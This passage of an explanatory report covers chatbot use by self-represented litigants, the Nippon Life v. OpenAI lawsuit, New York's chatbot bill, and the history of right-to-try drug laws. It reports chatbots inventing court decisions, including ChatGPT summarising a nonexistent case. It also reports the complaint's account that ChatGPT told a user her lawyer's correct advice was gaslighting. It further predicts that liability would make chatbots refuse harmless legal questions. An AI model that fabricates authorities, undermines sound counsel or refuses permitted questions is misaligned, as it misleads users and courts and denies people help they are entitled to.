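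The hardship explanation fits the data poorly. People who fall behind on debts usually become defendants, but Shah and Levy found that the number of cases with only the defendant unrepresented fell from an average of 4,650 a year before ChatGPT to 3,896 in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, cases with only the plaintiff unrepresented nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who get their court fees waived for poverty fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

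The political explanation is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary litigants with prisoners in the same districts, who file in the same courts but presumably have little access to chatbots. Relative to prisoners, ordinary litigants' rate of self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, or 5.7 points once the researchers removed an earlier upward trend. The comparison rules out changes in how a court counts cases or charges fees, which would affect both groups, but not a retreat by federal agencies, which would matter much less to prisoners. It is also limited because about nine in ten prisoners already represent themselves, so their share has little room to rise.

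The timing is also inconclusive. The gap grew from 1.5 points in fiscal 2024 to 6.6 a year later, when federal enforcement was shrinking. But average weekly ChatGPT users also rose that year, from about 150 million to 490 million.

The best evidence that chatbots contributed to the rise in self-representation is that the rise was largest in cases where plaintiffs have to write a long account of what happened. Zhang and colleagues found that self-representation went from 26% to 38% in civil rights suits but rose by only half a percentage point in intellectual property cases. California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form and don't allow lawyers to appear, had no rise. This is what one would expect if chatbots had made drafting easier. Chatbots probably explain a good part of the rise, but none of these studies can show how much.

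### Do more of them win?

Self-represented litigants still rarely win, and their win rate hasn't visibly improved. Shah and Levy sorted cases that ended within 180 days into four groups by outcome.

| How the case ended | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed it | About 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | About 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

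Georgetown Law points to the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as signs that outcomes may be improving for these litigants. But a dismissal is usually a defeat too, and dismissals and losses together fell only from about 79% to 76%. The data also don't include the terms of the settlements.

Cohen-Sasson compared the AI-like complaints with others filed since ChatGPT's release. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-like ones and 53.6% of the rest. Only 47 of the AI-like cases had ended in a clear judgment for one side, and the plaintiff won about three of them, far too few for a reliable comparison. Many recent cases are still open, and those that end quickly tend to be weak.

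The two results are compatible. If about one complaint in six is AI-like and judges dismiss those complaints 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only a little over one point, which would hardly show in Shah and Levy's totals.

The gap has at least two possible causes. A chatbot may produce a polished complaint that lacks the specific facts federal judges look for, or it may encourage people to file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped. Cohen-Sasson's data can't distinguish between them. A better chatbot could fix the first problem, but better drafting wouldn't help if the law doesn't allow the claim.

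More people may still be getting something from suing. Shah and Levy counted about 390 quick settlements a quarter before ChatGPT and more than 900 by mid-2025. Some of those people would never have sued without help, so they would have received nothing.

### Invented citations and extra work

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of such incidents, had recorded more than 500 by November 2025, involving both licensed lawyers and people representing themselves.

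The database contains only the fabrications that a court noticed, so it can't show how often they occur. Cohen-Sasson found that AI-like complaints contain more legal citations than others, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words compared with 4.4, but did not check whether the cited cases exist. Citing nonexistent cases may be the easiest fault to fix, since a clerk or a program can look up each citation. It is much harder to check whether a real case supports the argument.

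The volume of paperwork is a bigger problem for courts. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the motions, replies, orders and notices recorded in a case. In their first 180 days, self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries before ChatGPT and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Because the number of cases also rose, total entries per court increased by 158%. Cases with lawyers on both sides also grew, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so self-represented people are not the only source of the extra work. Courts still closed about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. But only Congress can add federal judges, and it has added few since 1990.

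Self-help tools can also burden the opposing party, since a defendant has to answer a motion even if a chatbot wrote it in two minutes. Licensing rules were written to protect the adviser's client, so they don't directly address this harm. Courts can address it in other ways, such as fining people for baseless filings or requiring persistent litigants to get permission before filing again.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

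One opponent has tried to use the licensing rule anyway. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, the US subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The following account comes only from its complaint, Nippon Life (2026). Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer after it stopped her disability payments. In January 2024 she accepted a settlement and gave up any further claim. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her this was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's answer was yes, and she dismissed her lawyers.

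Dela Torre then filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. The judge refused in February 2025, ruling that second thoughts were no reason to reopen a lawsuit. She added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit and made dozens more filings there. One of them cites a 2013 federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway* that does not exist. When Nippon Life's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the case, it summarised it for them. (There is a real Illinois Supreme Court decision of that name, from 2011, which also concerns arbitration.)

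Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and assisting an abuse of the courts. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to the Legal.io article *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) notes that the company also called ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a form book is also useful without using legal knowledge or skill. But a form book doesn't respond to a lawyer's letter by telling the client that the lawyer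 is manipulating her. Under the reasoning in the Dacey case, that personal element separates advice from publishing.

Nippon Life replied that it had sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its product. This is its better argument, but the insurer may have made it harder to use through its choice of law. Kalish points out that Nippon Life relied on a nineteenth-century Illinois law that bars any "person" from practising law without a licence, although a 1917 law that bars corporations from supplying legal services fits a company more obviously. Illinois courts can read "person" to include a company, but OpenAI could hardly have based an argument on that word under the 1917 law.

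The claims that require intent look weaker. To prove that OpenAI induced a breach of contract, Nippon Life must show that the company knew of the settlement and intended the breach. It argues that ChatGPT received information about the agreement in the conversation and that OpenAI monitors its users' chats. But automated monitoring for misuse is weak evidence that the company decided to interfere with one woman's insurance settlement.

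The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion had been reported. If Nippon Life wins on the licensing claim, the rule could apply to every chatbot that drafts a legal document in Illinois. If OpenAI wins because software can't practise law, using a chatbot to get around the rule becomes lawful there. The judge could also avoid the question, for example by finding that an opposing party can't bring this kind of claim.

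Nippon Life also notes in its complaint that on 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The change makes OpenAI's position look more like a medical disclaimer. By then Dela Torre had been using ChatGPT for legal help for months, and Nippon Life says the filings continued.

### New York's bill on chatbots

New York legislators were advancing a bill in March 2026 that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to the Legal.io article. As introduced, the Senate bill would also make a company liable if its chatbot gives a substantive answer that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it, even if the company notifies users that they are talking to a machine. Texas took the opposite approach in 1999, when a warning was enough.

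A company facing that liability would probably make its chatbot refuse many legal questions, including harmless ones, because New York's definition of legal practice is no clearer than any other state's. The bill would also give the right to sue to users, and users who like the advice won't sue. Dela Torre, for example, called ChatGPT a tool designed for people like her. The bill would have given Nippon Life no right to sue.

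### Whom does the licensing rule protect?

The oldest argument for the rule is that clients can't judge legal advice until it is too late. Kalish quotes an 1841 Illinois decision which held that the licensing law protected the public from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". A missed deadline or a badly worded settlement can be impossible to undo. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, and can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence if they give bad advice, but none of this applies to a chatbot. Current AI systems also still fail at much complex legal work. Zhang and colleagues report that in October 2026 the best model on a benchmark of law-firm tasks fully passed only about a quarter of them, though those tasks are much harder than answering a debt claim.

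The opposing argument is that the rule mainly protects lawyers from competition. In the early nineteenth century, many states let almost anyone practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the right to every voter. By Kalish's account, lawyers faced new competition later in the century from companies that did legal work outside the courtroom, and Illinois banned corporate legal practice in 1917. Enforcement today fits this argument, since many complaints come from lawyers and few from clients. England has managed without such a broad ban, letting anyone give general legal advice for a fee and reserving certain work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people.

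There is little sign so far that chatbots are taking work from lawyers, which would give the profession a strong financial reason to defend the rule. Zhang and colleagues, three researchers at micro1, a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, found that household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, and the number of federal cases with lawyers on both sides has not collapsed. The extra lawsuits seem to come largely from people who would not have hired a lawyer. If so, enforcing the rule against chatbots would bring lawyers few new clients and leave many people with no help at all.

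Protecting clients is a sound reason for the rule, but as states now enforce it, the rule does little to protect them. In New York, a trained pastor can be prosecuted for explaining a form, and the rule has not kept a general chatbot from drafting a whole lawsuit. Dela Torre's story, if the complaint is accurate, is the best evidence for the rule, because she already had a lawyer and his advice was right. But the rule could have helped her only if someone had enforced it against OpenAI before she asked her question.

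### Proposals to change the rule

The National Center for State Courts, which advises state judges and court administrators, wants states to modernise their definitions of unlicensed legal practice. In a 2025 paper with the Thomson Reuters Institute, it argued that uncertainty about what the ban covers discourages tools that could help people without lawyers. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI products, so its research arm is not neutral on this subject, but the complaint about uncertainty is well founded. After more than fifty years of disputes, a developer still can't tell from most state laws whether a program that fills in an eviction form is legal.

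In a guide from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, Bednarz and colleagues encourage regulators to publish policies stating which unlicensed services they will not prosecute, as Colorado did in 2025. Regulators can do this without waiting for a legislature and can withdraw the policy if consumers get hurt, but the risk of withdrawal may make developers hesitate to invest. Other regulators allow named firms to operate under supervision, as Utah does in its sandbox and as the English regulator did with Garfield, an AI law firm.

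North Carolina's 2016 law is an example of a narrower rule with real conditions. One of its main conditions, that a lawyer review every template, doesn't work for chatbots because they write a new document each time. A state could instead test a sample of a chatbot's answers on the most common legal problems, such as eviction and debt, and require the company to accept liability for errors. OpenAI would find the liability requirement harder to accept, since its defence in Chicago is that the user is responsible.

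Both proposals would mostly help specialised tools, since general chatbots already dominate the market without permission. A specialised tool might still draw people away from chatbots if it were better, but nobody yet knows whether it would be. The federal filing studies don't show this, because they record how lawsuits end and not whether a tenant kept her home. A regulator that agreed not to prosecute firms could ask them to report such outcomes in return.

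## What did the campaigns for a right to try unapproved drugs change?

Americans have campaigned for access to unapproved drugs since at least the 1970s and have changed a good deal of law, but only the AIDS activists of the late 1980s and early 1990s clearly changed which drugs large numbers of patients could get. The best-known victory, the federal Right to Try Act of 2018, let some patients get unapproved drugs without asking the FDA. But the FDA was already granting about 99% of requests, and patients who went without a drug usually did so because the maker wouldn't supply it.

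### Laetrile

Laetrile is chemically related to amygdalin, a substance in apricot kernels that can release cyanide in the body. Ernst Krebs Jr. and his father began giving it to cancer patients in California in the early 1950s. In 1970 the FDA allowed a foundation that promoted laetrile to start a human trial, then withdrew permission because animal tests were unpromising and the application had gaps. Supporters took the reversal as proof that the government was blocking a cure.

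Petersen and Markle (1979), in *Politics and Science in the Laetrile Controversy*, explain how the movement for laetrile, an unapproved cancer drug, grew. Its supporters had failed to persuade scientists, so they went to the courts and state legislatures, where they could argue about freedom of choice instead of the drug's effect on tumours. Legislators heard many personal stories. One witness told a joint hearing of the Nevada Legislature (1977) that laetrile had brought her cousin great relief after drastic side effects from radiation and chemotherapy. In a Harris poll the same year, two-thirds of Americans favoured legalising it in their state. Petersen and Markle counted 17 states that had done so, and by January 1982 the number was 27, according to NZPA's *Laetrile 'not effective' as cancer cure*, a New Zealand news agency report.

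Patients and sellers campaigned together. Cecile Hoffman, a San Diego schoolteacher, founded a support group in 1963 because she believed laetrile was controlling her breast cancer. She died of the cancer six years later. Wilson's *The Rise and Fall of Laetrile*, a hostile history, also describes John Richardson, a California general practitioner who became a laetrile specialist and raised his net income from about $10,400 to $173,000 in two years.

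State laws couldn't legalise shipments across state lines, so the federal ban still mattered. In 1975, cancer patients and their spouses sued to lift it. A federal appeals court sided with them, reasoning that the words "safe" and "effective" had no sensible meaning for people who would die of cancer whatever they took.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 1979. In *United States v. Rutherford*, Marshall (1979) wrote that a drug need not cure anyone to be effective, since it can also prolong life or reduce pain. He considered a drug safe if its likely benefit justifies its risk, and noted that dying patients can be harmed too. He argued that doctors often can't tell who is terminally ill except in retrospect, so an exemption for the dying would include some people whom ordinary treatment could have saved. He also expected sellers to exploit the exemption, and listed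 earlier supposed cancer cures, including peat moss and a paste of glycerin and limburger cheese.

The Court decided only what the drug statute meant. It did not rule on whether patients had a constitutional right to laetrile, and it left any exemption to legislators. Later campaigns sought both a constitutional right and a legislative exemption. The ban was only partly effective, because lower-court orders let terminally ill patients import laetrile with a doctor's affidavit until 1987, and others went to clinics in Tijuana.

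### The laetrile trial

By 1978, more than 70,000 Americans had reportedly taken laetrile. That year the federal National Cancer Institute asked practitioners for cases in which it had seemed to help. They sent 93, of which 67 had usable records, and an expert panel judged that tumours had shrunk in six. The institute considered this enough to sponsor trials.

The main trial, published in 1982, gave laetrile to 178 people with advanced cancer. Of the 175 who could be evaluated, one had a partial response, which lasted ten weeks. Seven months after the course of injections, the cancer had progressed in every patient. A fifth of them had reported some relief of symptoms, though for most it didn't last, so the testimonials legislators heard may well have been honest.

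The trial had no control group, so it couldn't rule out a small gain in survival. But it was a good test of whether laetrile controls cancer, because tumours very rarely shrink without treatment. It also casts doubt on the six earlier successes, which practitioners had picked from a very large number of patients, some of whom were also having chemotherapy. Selecting cases this way can make a nearly useless drug look effective.

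Popular demand led to a trial of laetrile, which its sellers had not managed in about thirty years, but more than twenty states legalised the drug before the results were known. Rosen and Shorr (1979) warned in *Laetrile*, a review of the legal disputes, that political pressure might lead Congress to loosen the requirement that drugs be effective. Congress did not loosen it, and use of laetrile fell sharply after the Supreme Court's ruling.

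### AIDS activists and accelerated approval

AIDS activists had a stronger case because they wanted drugs that scientists also thought promising. In October 1988, when AZT was the only approved drug for HIV, protesters from ACT UP blockaded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Activists also taught themselves how trials worked and argued with researchers over how to design them. Gounder names Mark Harrington and Peter Staley among those who pushed their way into the agency's deliberations.

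One of the campaigners' demands was a parallel track, which would give people who couldn't join a trial the drug being tested while researchers collected data on them. The government adopted it as policy in 1992. The maker of stavudine, an HIV drug, then gave it to more than 10,000 people outside its main trial and randomly assigned them to one of two doses. This let researchers compare side effects, which was more useful evidence than most early access schemes have produced.

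The other reform was accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug on early evidence and requires the maker to confirm the benefit later. The early evidence is usually a surrogate measure, a laboratory result that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. For HIV, the measure was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys. The FDA approved the drug ddI on this basis in 1991 and issued formal rules in 1992.

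Some activists soon worried about how little anyone knew about the new drugs. Gounder points out that ddI had reached the market without proof that it prolonged life. The FDA approved another drug, ddC, after a trial in which twice as many patients died on ddC alone as on AZT, though the approval was for using the two drugs together. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to give accelerated approval to a new drug, saquinavir, until its maker had tested it in a much larger trial. Other AIDS activists objected, and the FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995.

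Gounder credits the demand for proof with helping to produce the drug combinations that made HIV survivable from 1996. That is plausible, but saquinavir and some of the other drugs in those combinations had received accelerated approval, so early access deserves some of the credit too. Makers have a mixed record of later confirming the benefit of drugs approved this way.

### Abigail Alliance

Abigail Burroughs, a student at the University of Virginia, died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. She had tried and failed to get cancer drugs that were still in trials. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA in 2003. It argued that terminally ill adults with no approved options have a constitutional right to buy drugs that have passed phase 1. In this first stage of human testing, researchers give a drug to a few dozen people, mainly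 to find a safe dose.

In 2006, a federal appeals panel in Washington ruled two to one that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to try some unapproved drugs. The full court reversed that ruling by eight votes to two in August 2007, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, a suit against the FDA commissioner. The Constitution protects an unwritten right only if it has deep roots in American history, and the majority instead found a long history of governments regulating risky drugs. Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, compared seeking a drug to self-defense, which the law has always allowed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008.

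The self-defence comparison depends on how likely the drug is to work. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Right–to-Try Does Not Undermine Clinical Trials* (2026), an article by a supporter of wider access, puts a drug's chance of approval after phase 1 at 10%. Some drugs fail for lack of money rather than lack of effect, but a patient who chose a drug at this stage would still probably get one that didn't help.

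### What the 2018 Act allowed

After losing in court, campaigners went to legislators, as the *Rutherford* opinion had suggested. The Goldwater Institute wrote a model state law, Colorado passed the first version in 2014, and 40 states had right-to-try laws before the federal one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018). State laws couldn't waive federal drug rules, so they mainly put pressure on Congress. President Trump signed the federal Act on 30 May 2018.

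According to the FDA's *Right to Try*, eligible patients must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify this without being paid by the drug's maker to do so, and the patient must give written consent. The drug must have completed phase 1 and still be in active development. Neither the FDA nor an ethics board reviews the request. The Act also shields makers and doctors from most lawsuits, except over conduct such as gross negligence.

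The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* notes that the Act limits how the FDA can use data on patients' outcomes. In general, the FDA may consider those outcomes in reviewing the drug only if they are critical to judging its safety or if the maker asks. Congress meant this to reassure companies that a death under right to try wouldn't keep their drug from being approved, but as a result the FDA may learn little from these patients.

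### How many people have used it

Drug makers must report each year how many patients they treated, but the FDA publishes only the number of drugs. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 for 2023 and 5 for 2024. The total is 21, or fewer if a drug appears in more than one period. The FDA did not use outcome data from any of these drugs in a marketing review.

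President Trump has repeatedly said that the Act saved thousands of lives. FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence for its article *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) but received none, and the FDA didn't answer a request for patient numbers. If 21 drugs had saved even 2,000 people, there would be about 95 survivors per drug, nearly all of them unknown to the public. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the site that she knew of only "a handful of reported cases". The Goldwater Institute, which calls the law's record proven, said privacy laws prevent it from tracking the law's use.

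The same article cites a survey of 238 community oncologists, of whom 14% had tried to get drugs through right to try and 46% through expanded access, the older programme that requires FDA permission. Even 14% is a lot of interest for a law with so few drugs. The survey counted attempts, many of which may have failed because the drug company refused.

### Why companies became the real limit

Expanded access also starts with the company, according to *Expanded Access* (2026), a set of slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, an FDA-linked nonprofit. The patient's doctor asks the company for the drug and, if it agrees, gets a letter saying so and applies to an ethics board and the FDA. Treatment can begin after 30 days or as soon as the FDA authorises it. In an emergency, the FDA can authorise treatment by telephone and the paperwork follows. The patient must have no satisfactory alternative,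 and supplying the drug must not interfere with its trials.

The FDA approves nearly every request. The yearly figures below are totals of the single-patient requests for drugs and biological products in the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*.

| Fiscal year | Requests | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,777 | 1,743 |
| 2020 | 9,242 | 9,201 |
| 2021 | 2,261 | 2,248 |
| 2022 | 2,396 | 2,353 |
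| 2023 | 2,288 | 2,261 |

In 2020, about two-thirds of the requests were emergency ones to the FDA centre that regulates blood products, probably for plasma from people who had recovered from Covid. The FDA received roughly 2,000 requests in each of the other years, compared with about 1,200 a year in the six years to 2015 (7,176 in total).

The FDA's 99% approval rate overstates access, because requests that companies turn down never reach the agency. RAPS reports that the FDA believes companies deny most requests, often citing supply or safety. Some companies refuse all requests, including the German cancer drug company 4SC, according to its entry in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's company directory. Nobody publishes a national count of refusals, but Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to say no.

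Companies' reasons for refusing to provide unapproved drugs are mostly commercial and hard to change by law. Early in development, a company may have made only enough of the drug for its trials. Patients outside the trials are often sicker, so more of them will die or have complications, and the bad publicity could make it harder for a small firm to raise its next round of investment. Under both federal routes, a company may charge only its costs. The one advantage right to try offers companies over expanded access is that they can avoid the FDA, and large firms don't want to. They need the FDA's approval eventually, and Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at New York University, points out that the agency has confidential safety data from other trials and can use it to improve a treatment plan. Johnson & Johnson has cited the same reason for requiring FDA oversight.

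The campaign for the Act may have helped indirectly. Jeffrey Singer, a surgeon at the libertarian Cato Institute, supported the Act but now says it failed. He still thinks the campaign publicised expanded access and pushed the FDA to simplify the application, which now takes about 45 minutes. The timing fits, since the FDA introduced the shorter form in 2016, while states were passing right-to-try laws. Requests have risen since then, but there were also more experimental drugs to request, and nobody has separated the effect of the campaign from the effect of having more drugs.

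### Individualised treatments and Montana

Campaigners have since asked for broader laws. The Goldwater Institute's second model law covers treatments designed for one person's genes, which don't suit large trials because there may be only one patient. Arizona and several other states adopted such laws before Texas did in 2025 (Tuccille, 2025, *Texans Gain the Right To Try Individualized Medical Treatments*, Reason). Texas had already extended its right-to-try law to patients with severe chronic illness in 2023.

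Montana went much further in 2025. It allowed centres where anyone can get a drug that has passed phase 1, with a doctor's recommendation and informed consent. A patient doesn't have to be dying, or even ill. To stay outside federal law, the makers have to produce the drugs in Montana. The state also lets companies make a profit, which addresses one of their main reasons for refusing. But a company that depends on the FDA for approval elsewhere may not want to test the limits of a state's power. The article in Pharmaceutical Executive asks the agency to promise enforcement discretion because credible firms are staying away without it.

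In June 2026, Senator Ron Johnson introduced the *Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would loosen several conditions in the 2018 Act. Diana Harshbarger, one of the bill's sponsors in the House, said the regulatory system "was built for a different time" (Sen. Ron Johnson, *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act*, 2026).

| | Expanded access | 2018 Act | Montana, 2025 | 2026 federal bill |
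|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Serious or life-threatening disease, no satisfactory alternative | Life-threatening disease, approved options exhausted, no trial open to the patient | Anyone with a doctor's recommendation | Life-threatening or severely debilitating illness, approved options "considered" |
| Treatment | Experimental drug | Experimental drug past phase 1 | Experimental drug past phase 1, made in Montana | Drug based on the patient's own genetic profile, with no phase 1 requirement |
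| FDA permission | Needed | Not needed | Not needed under state law | Not needed |

None of these routes requires a company to supply anything. Rep. Harshbarger's summary for supporters, *The Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act*, describes a stricter bill than the actual text. In the summary, patients get access only when no approved treatments remain, but the bill requires only that they have considered approved treatments. The consent form may require more, since one version has patients attest that approved treatments are unlikely to help. The summary also includes ethics board oversight. The bill requires treatment at a facility that has given the government a written commitment to protect research subjects, but it also extends the exemptions under which right-to-try requests need no ethics board review.

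According to the summary, the bill will also generate useful clinical data. As introduced, however, it doesn't appear to extend even the 2018 Act's annual reporting requirement to individualised treatments. In draft guidance from February 2026, the FDA proposed an alternative under which a maker could win approval for such treatments partly by showing a plausible biological mechanism. The bill's sponsors correctly object that the agency can withdraw guidance at any time.

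### The case for letting patients decide

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, defends a much broader right in her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). Her argument starts from informed consent. A competent patient may refuse a life-saving operation, even if her doctor thinks that is foolish, because it is her body and she knows best what matters to her. Flanigan thinks the same reasons entitle the patient to take a drug whose risks officials think outweigh its benefits. She also argues, in remarks Tuccille quotes, that review kills some patients by delaying useful drugs, and others because the cost of testing discouraged anyone from developing a drug for them.

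Singer makes a similar case in an article for the Cato Institute. He argues that the FDA decides whether a drug is good enough for the whole market, while a dying person is deciding whether to take the risk herself. Ideally, he would have private bodies certify drugs without being able to block them. Unlike some campaigners, he would also let companies and doctors choose whether to take part. In the nearer term, he proposes making expanded access easier through standing protocols that any doctor could use, one ethics board instead of several, an FDA answer within 24 to 48 hours, and clearer protection from lawsuits.

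Many critics of right to try would accept some of those proposals. The harder dispute is over where patients would get the information to make an informed choice. Companies run expensive trials largely because they can't sell a drug without them. If patients could buy drugs after phase 1, a private certifier would have to persuade companies to pay for evidence that might ruin their sales. Laetrile's sellers never paid for such evidence in some thirty years, even though a good trial result would have won the argument for them. Buying a drug also differs from refusing an operation because it involves a seller, and the patient usually depends on what the seller tells her.

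Flanigan's point about delay still holds despite this objection. Patients do die waiting for drugs that turn out to work, and regulators get little blame for those deaths. That is a reason for faster review and easier early access, but it doesn't show that abolishing the requirement would save more people than it harmed.

### False hope and lost evidence

Some critics object that right-to-try laws give patients false hope. This is a weak objection to the patient's choice, since someone who knows that a drug has a 5% chance of helping isn't deceived if she takes it. It is a much stronger objection to politicians who announce thousands of saved lives, because that changes what patients believe about their chances. The word "right" can also give false hope, because it suggests that somebody has to supply the drug. Singer and Bateman-House both agree about the word, and Bateman-House thinks some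 patients benefited only because the publicity led them to ask for something they could already have had.

Gounder objects that the AIDS activists wanted both access and evidence about whether the drugs worked, while the new bill keeps only the access. She says the parallel track survives as expanded access, but this overstates the role of expanded access in producing evidence. According to FDA slides, its main purpose is treatment, whereas a trial collects data systematically. Gounder gives the example of Covid plasma. More than 100,000 Americans received it through an expanded access programme, and the United States largely failed to run the randomised trials that could have shown whether it worked. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial randomly assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients and found that plasma did not reduce deaths.

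The article in Pharmaceutical Executive argues that most patients couldn't have joined a trial anyway. The entry criteria for 38 trials for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, would have excluded 60% of patients at diagnosis, and more than 90% of Alzheimer's patients don't qualify for the leading trials. Treating these patients takes nobody away from research and could show how a drug works in sicker people. This is a good argument for expanded access and the 2018 Act, both of which require that patients have few other options.

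The article says that two-thirds of clinical trials fail for reasons other than poor results, most often because they can't recruit enough patients, but the figure covers only trials that stopped early. Recruitment trouble is also a poor argument for Montana's law, which doesn't require patients to be ineligible for a trial. If recruitment is the problem, selling the drug to people who could have enrolled would make it worse, particularly when trial participants have a good chance of getting a placebo. Montana's centres would also have no control group to compare their outcomes with, and the laetrile case files are a warning that sellers and hopeful doctors can misread such data.

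Fernandez Lynch warned before the Act passed that it threatened the FDA's public health mission. So far, right to try has involved 21 drugs or fewer, which is too few to have done much damage to research or much good. The laws that let companies profit could change this.

### Does the argument carry over to chatbots?

Few of the obstacles that limited right-to-try laws apply to chatbots. Companies refused to supply unapproved drugs, but OpenAI advertises ChatGPT Health and offers ordinary ChatGPT for free. A right-to-try law for medical chatbots would therefore add little access. If it copied the 2018 Act's shield against lawsuits, its main effect would be to weaken one of the few controls that now apply to these chatbots.

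The argument that dying patients have nothing to lose doesn't apply to chatbots either. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health aren't dying, most still see a doctor, and someone with early signs of a stroke has a great deal to lose. Marshall's warning in *Rutherford* is more relevant to them. He thought the worst harm of an ineffective drug was that patients would give up a treatment that worked, and a chatbot can cause similar harm by telling someone that an appointment can wait.

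Flanigan's argument from self-determination is in one way stronger for chatbots than for drugs, because asking a question is a milder act than injecting a drug, and the user can ignore the answer. But the argument covers only risks that people take for themselves. Many people ask on behalf of a child or an elderly parent, who may have had no say. In legal disputes, an opponent can bear the cost. Nippon Life says this happened when it had to answer dozens of motions that it believes ChatGPT drafted.

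Critics of right to try worry that early access will draw patients away from clinical trials. ChatGPT's popularity as a medical adviser doesn't do this, because no trial of that use is recruiting patients. There is also no trial that anyone must finish after release, as accelerated approval required. Collecting evidence would be much easier than it was for HIV drugs, since a company can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot overnight, but it would still have to find out what happened to their health.

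Laetrile is a closer parallel to chatbots than the drugs in the 2018 Act are. Its sellers were eager, its users needed nobody's permission in practice, and its reputation rested on personal stories. An important difference is that chatbots answer many medical questions correctly, while laetrile did almost nothing. But in both cases the public was using the product long before there was a good trial of it, and laetrile got one only because a government agency paid for it.

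## When have safety rules given way to public demand, and when have they held?

In 12 of the 15 American cases compared here, safety rules gave way when many people were already using the product and held when it had not yet reached them. Eight of the 15 are the legal tools and unapproved drugs described earlier, and the other seven concern cars, food, tobacco, medicines and medical tests. The seat-belt interlock didn't involve approving a product, but it counts as a safety gate because drivers couldn't start their cars until they had buckled up.

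### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s only 12% to 15% of Americans wore seat belts, though every new car had them. The federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), preferred air bags, which work automatically, but they weren't ready. As a stopgap, NHTSA required 1974 models, starting in August 1973, to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

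NHTSA had hardly tested the seat belt interlock. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a report to Congress, found only one earlier study that the agency had funded, of people driving rental cars. They wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and on about 50% with only a buzzer and a light, but the difference was not significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the interlock if their own car had one.

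At first, more drivers wore seat belts in cars with the interlock. A study at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore them, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had buzzers. But many owners soon found ways to bypass the interlock. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, who had bypassed her own, cited an insurance institute's finding that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had done so too.

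Drivers also wrote to Congress, which reportedly received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor. The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. On 27 October 1974 President Ford signed a law that barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. In his signing statement, Ford (1974) still urged Americans to wear seat belts.

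Most drivers did not wear seat belts after Congress repealed the 1974 interlock rule, which had kept new cars from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. In a later test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers wore belts with the eight-second reminder and 12.8% with no reminder. Belts cut the risk of death in a crash by about 45% for people in the front seats, so the repeal probably led to more deaths, though fewer than the early figures suggest, because the interlock's effect was already fading. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in 2002, largely because states passed laws that fined people for not wearing a belt, which the public accepted within two decades of rejecting the interlock.

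### Saccharin

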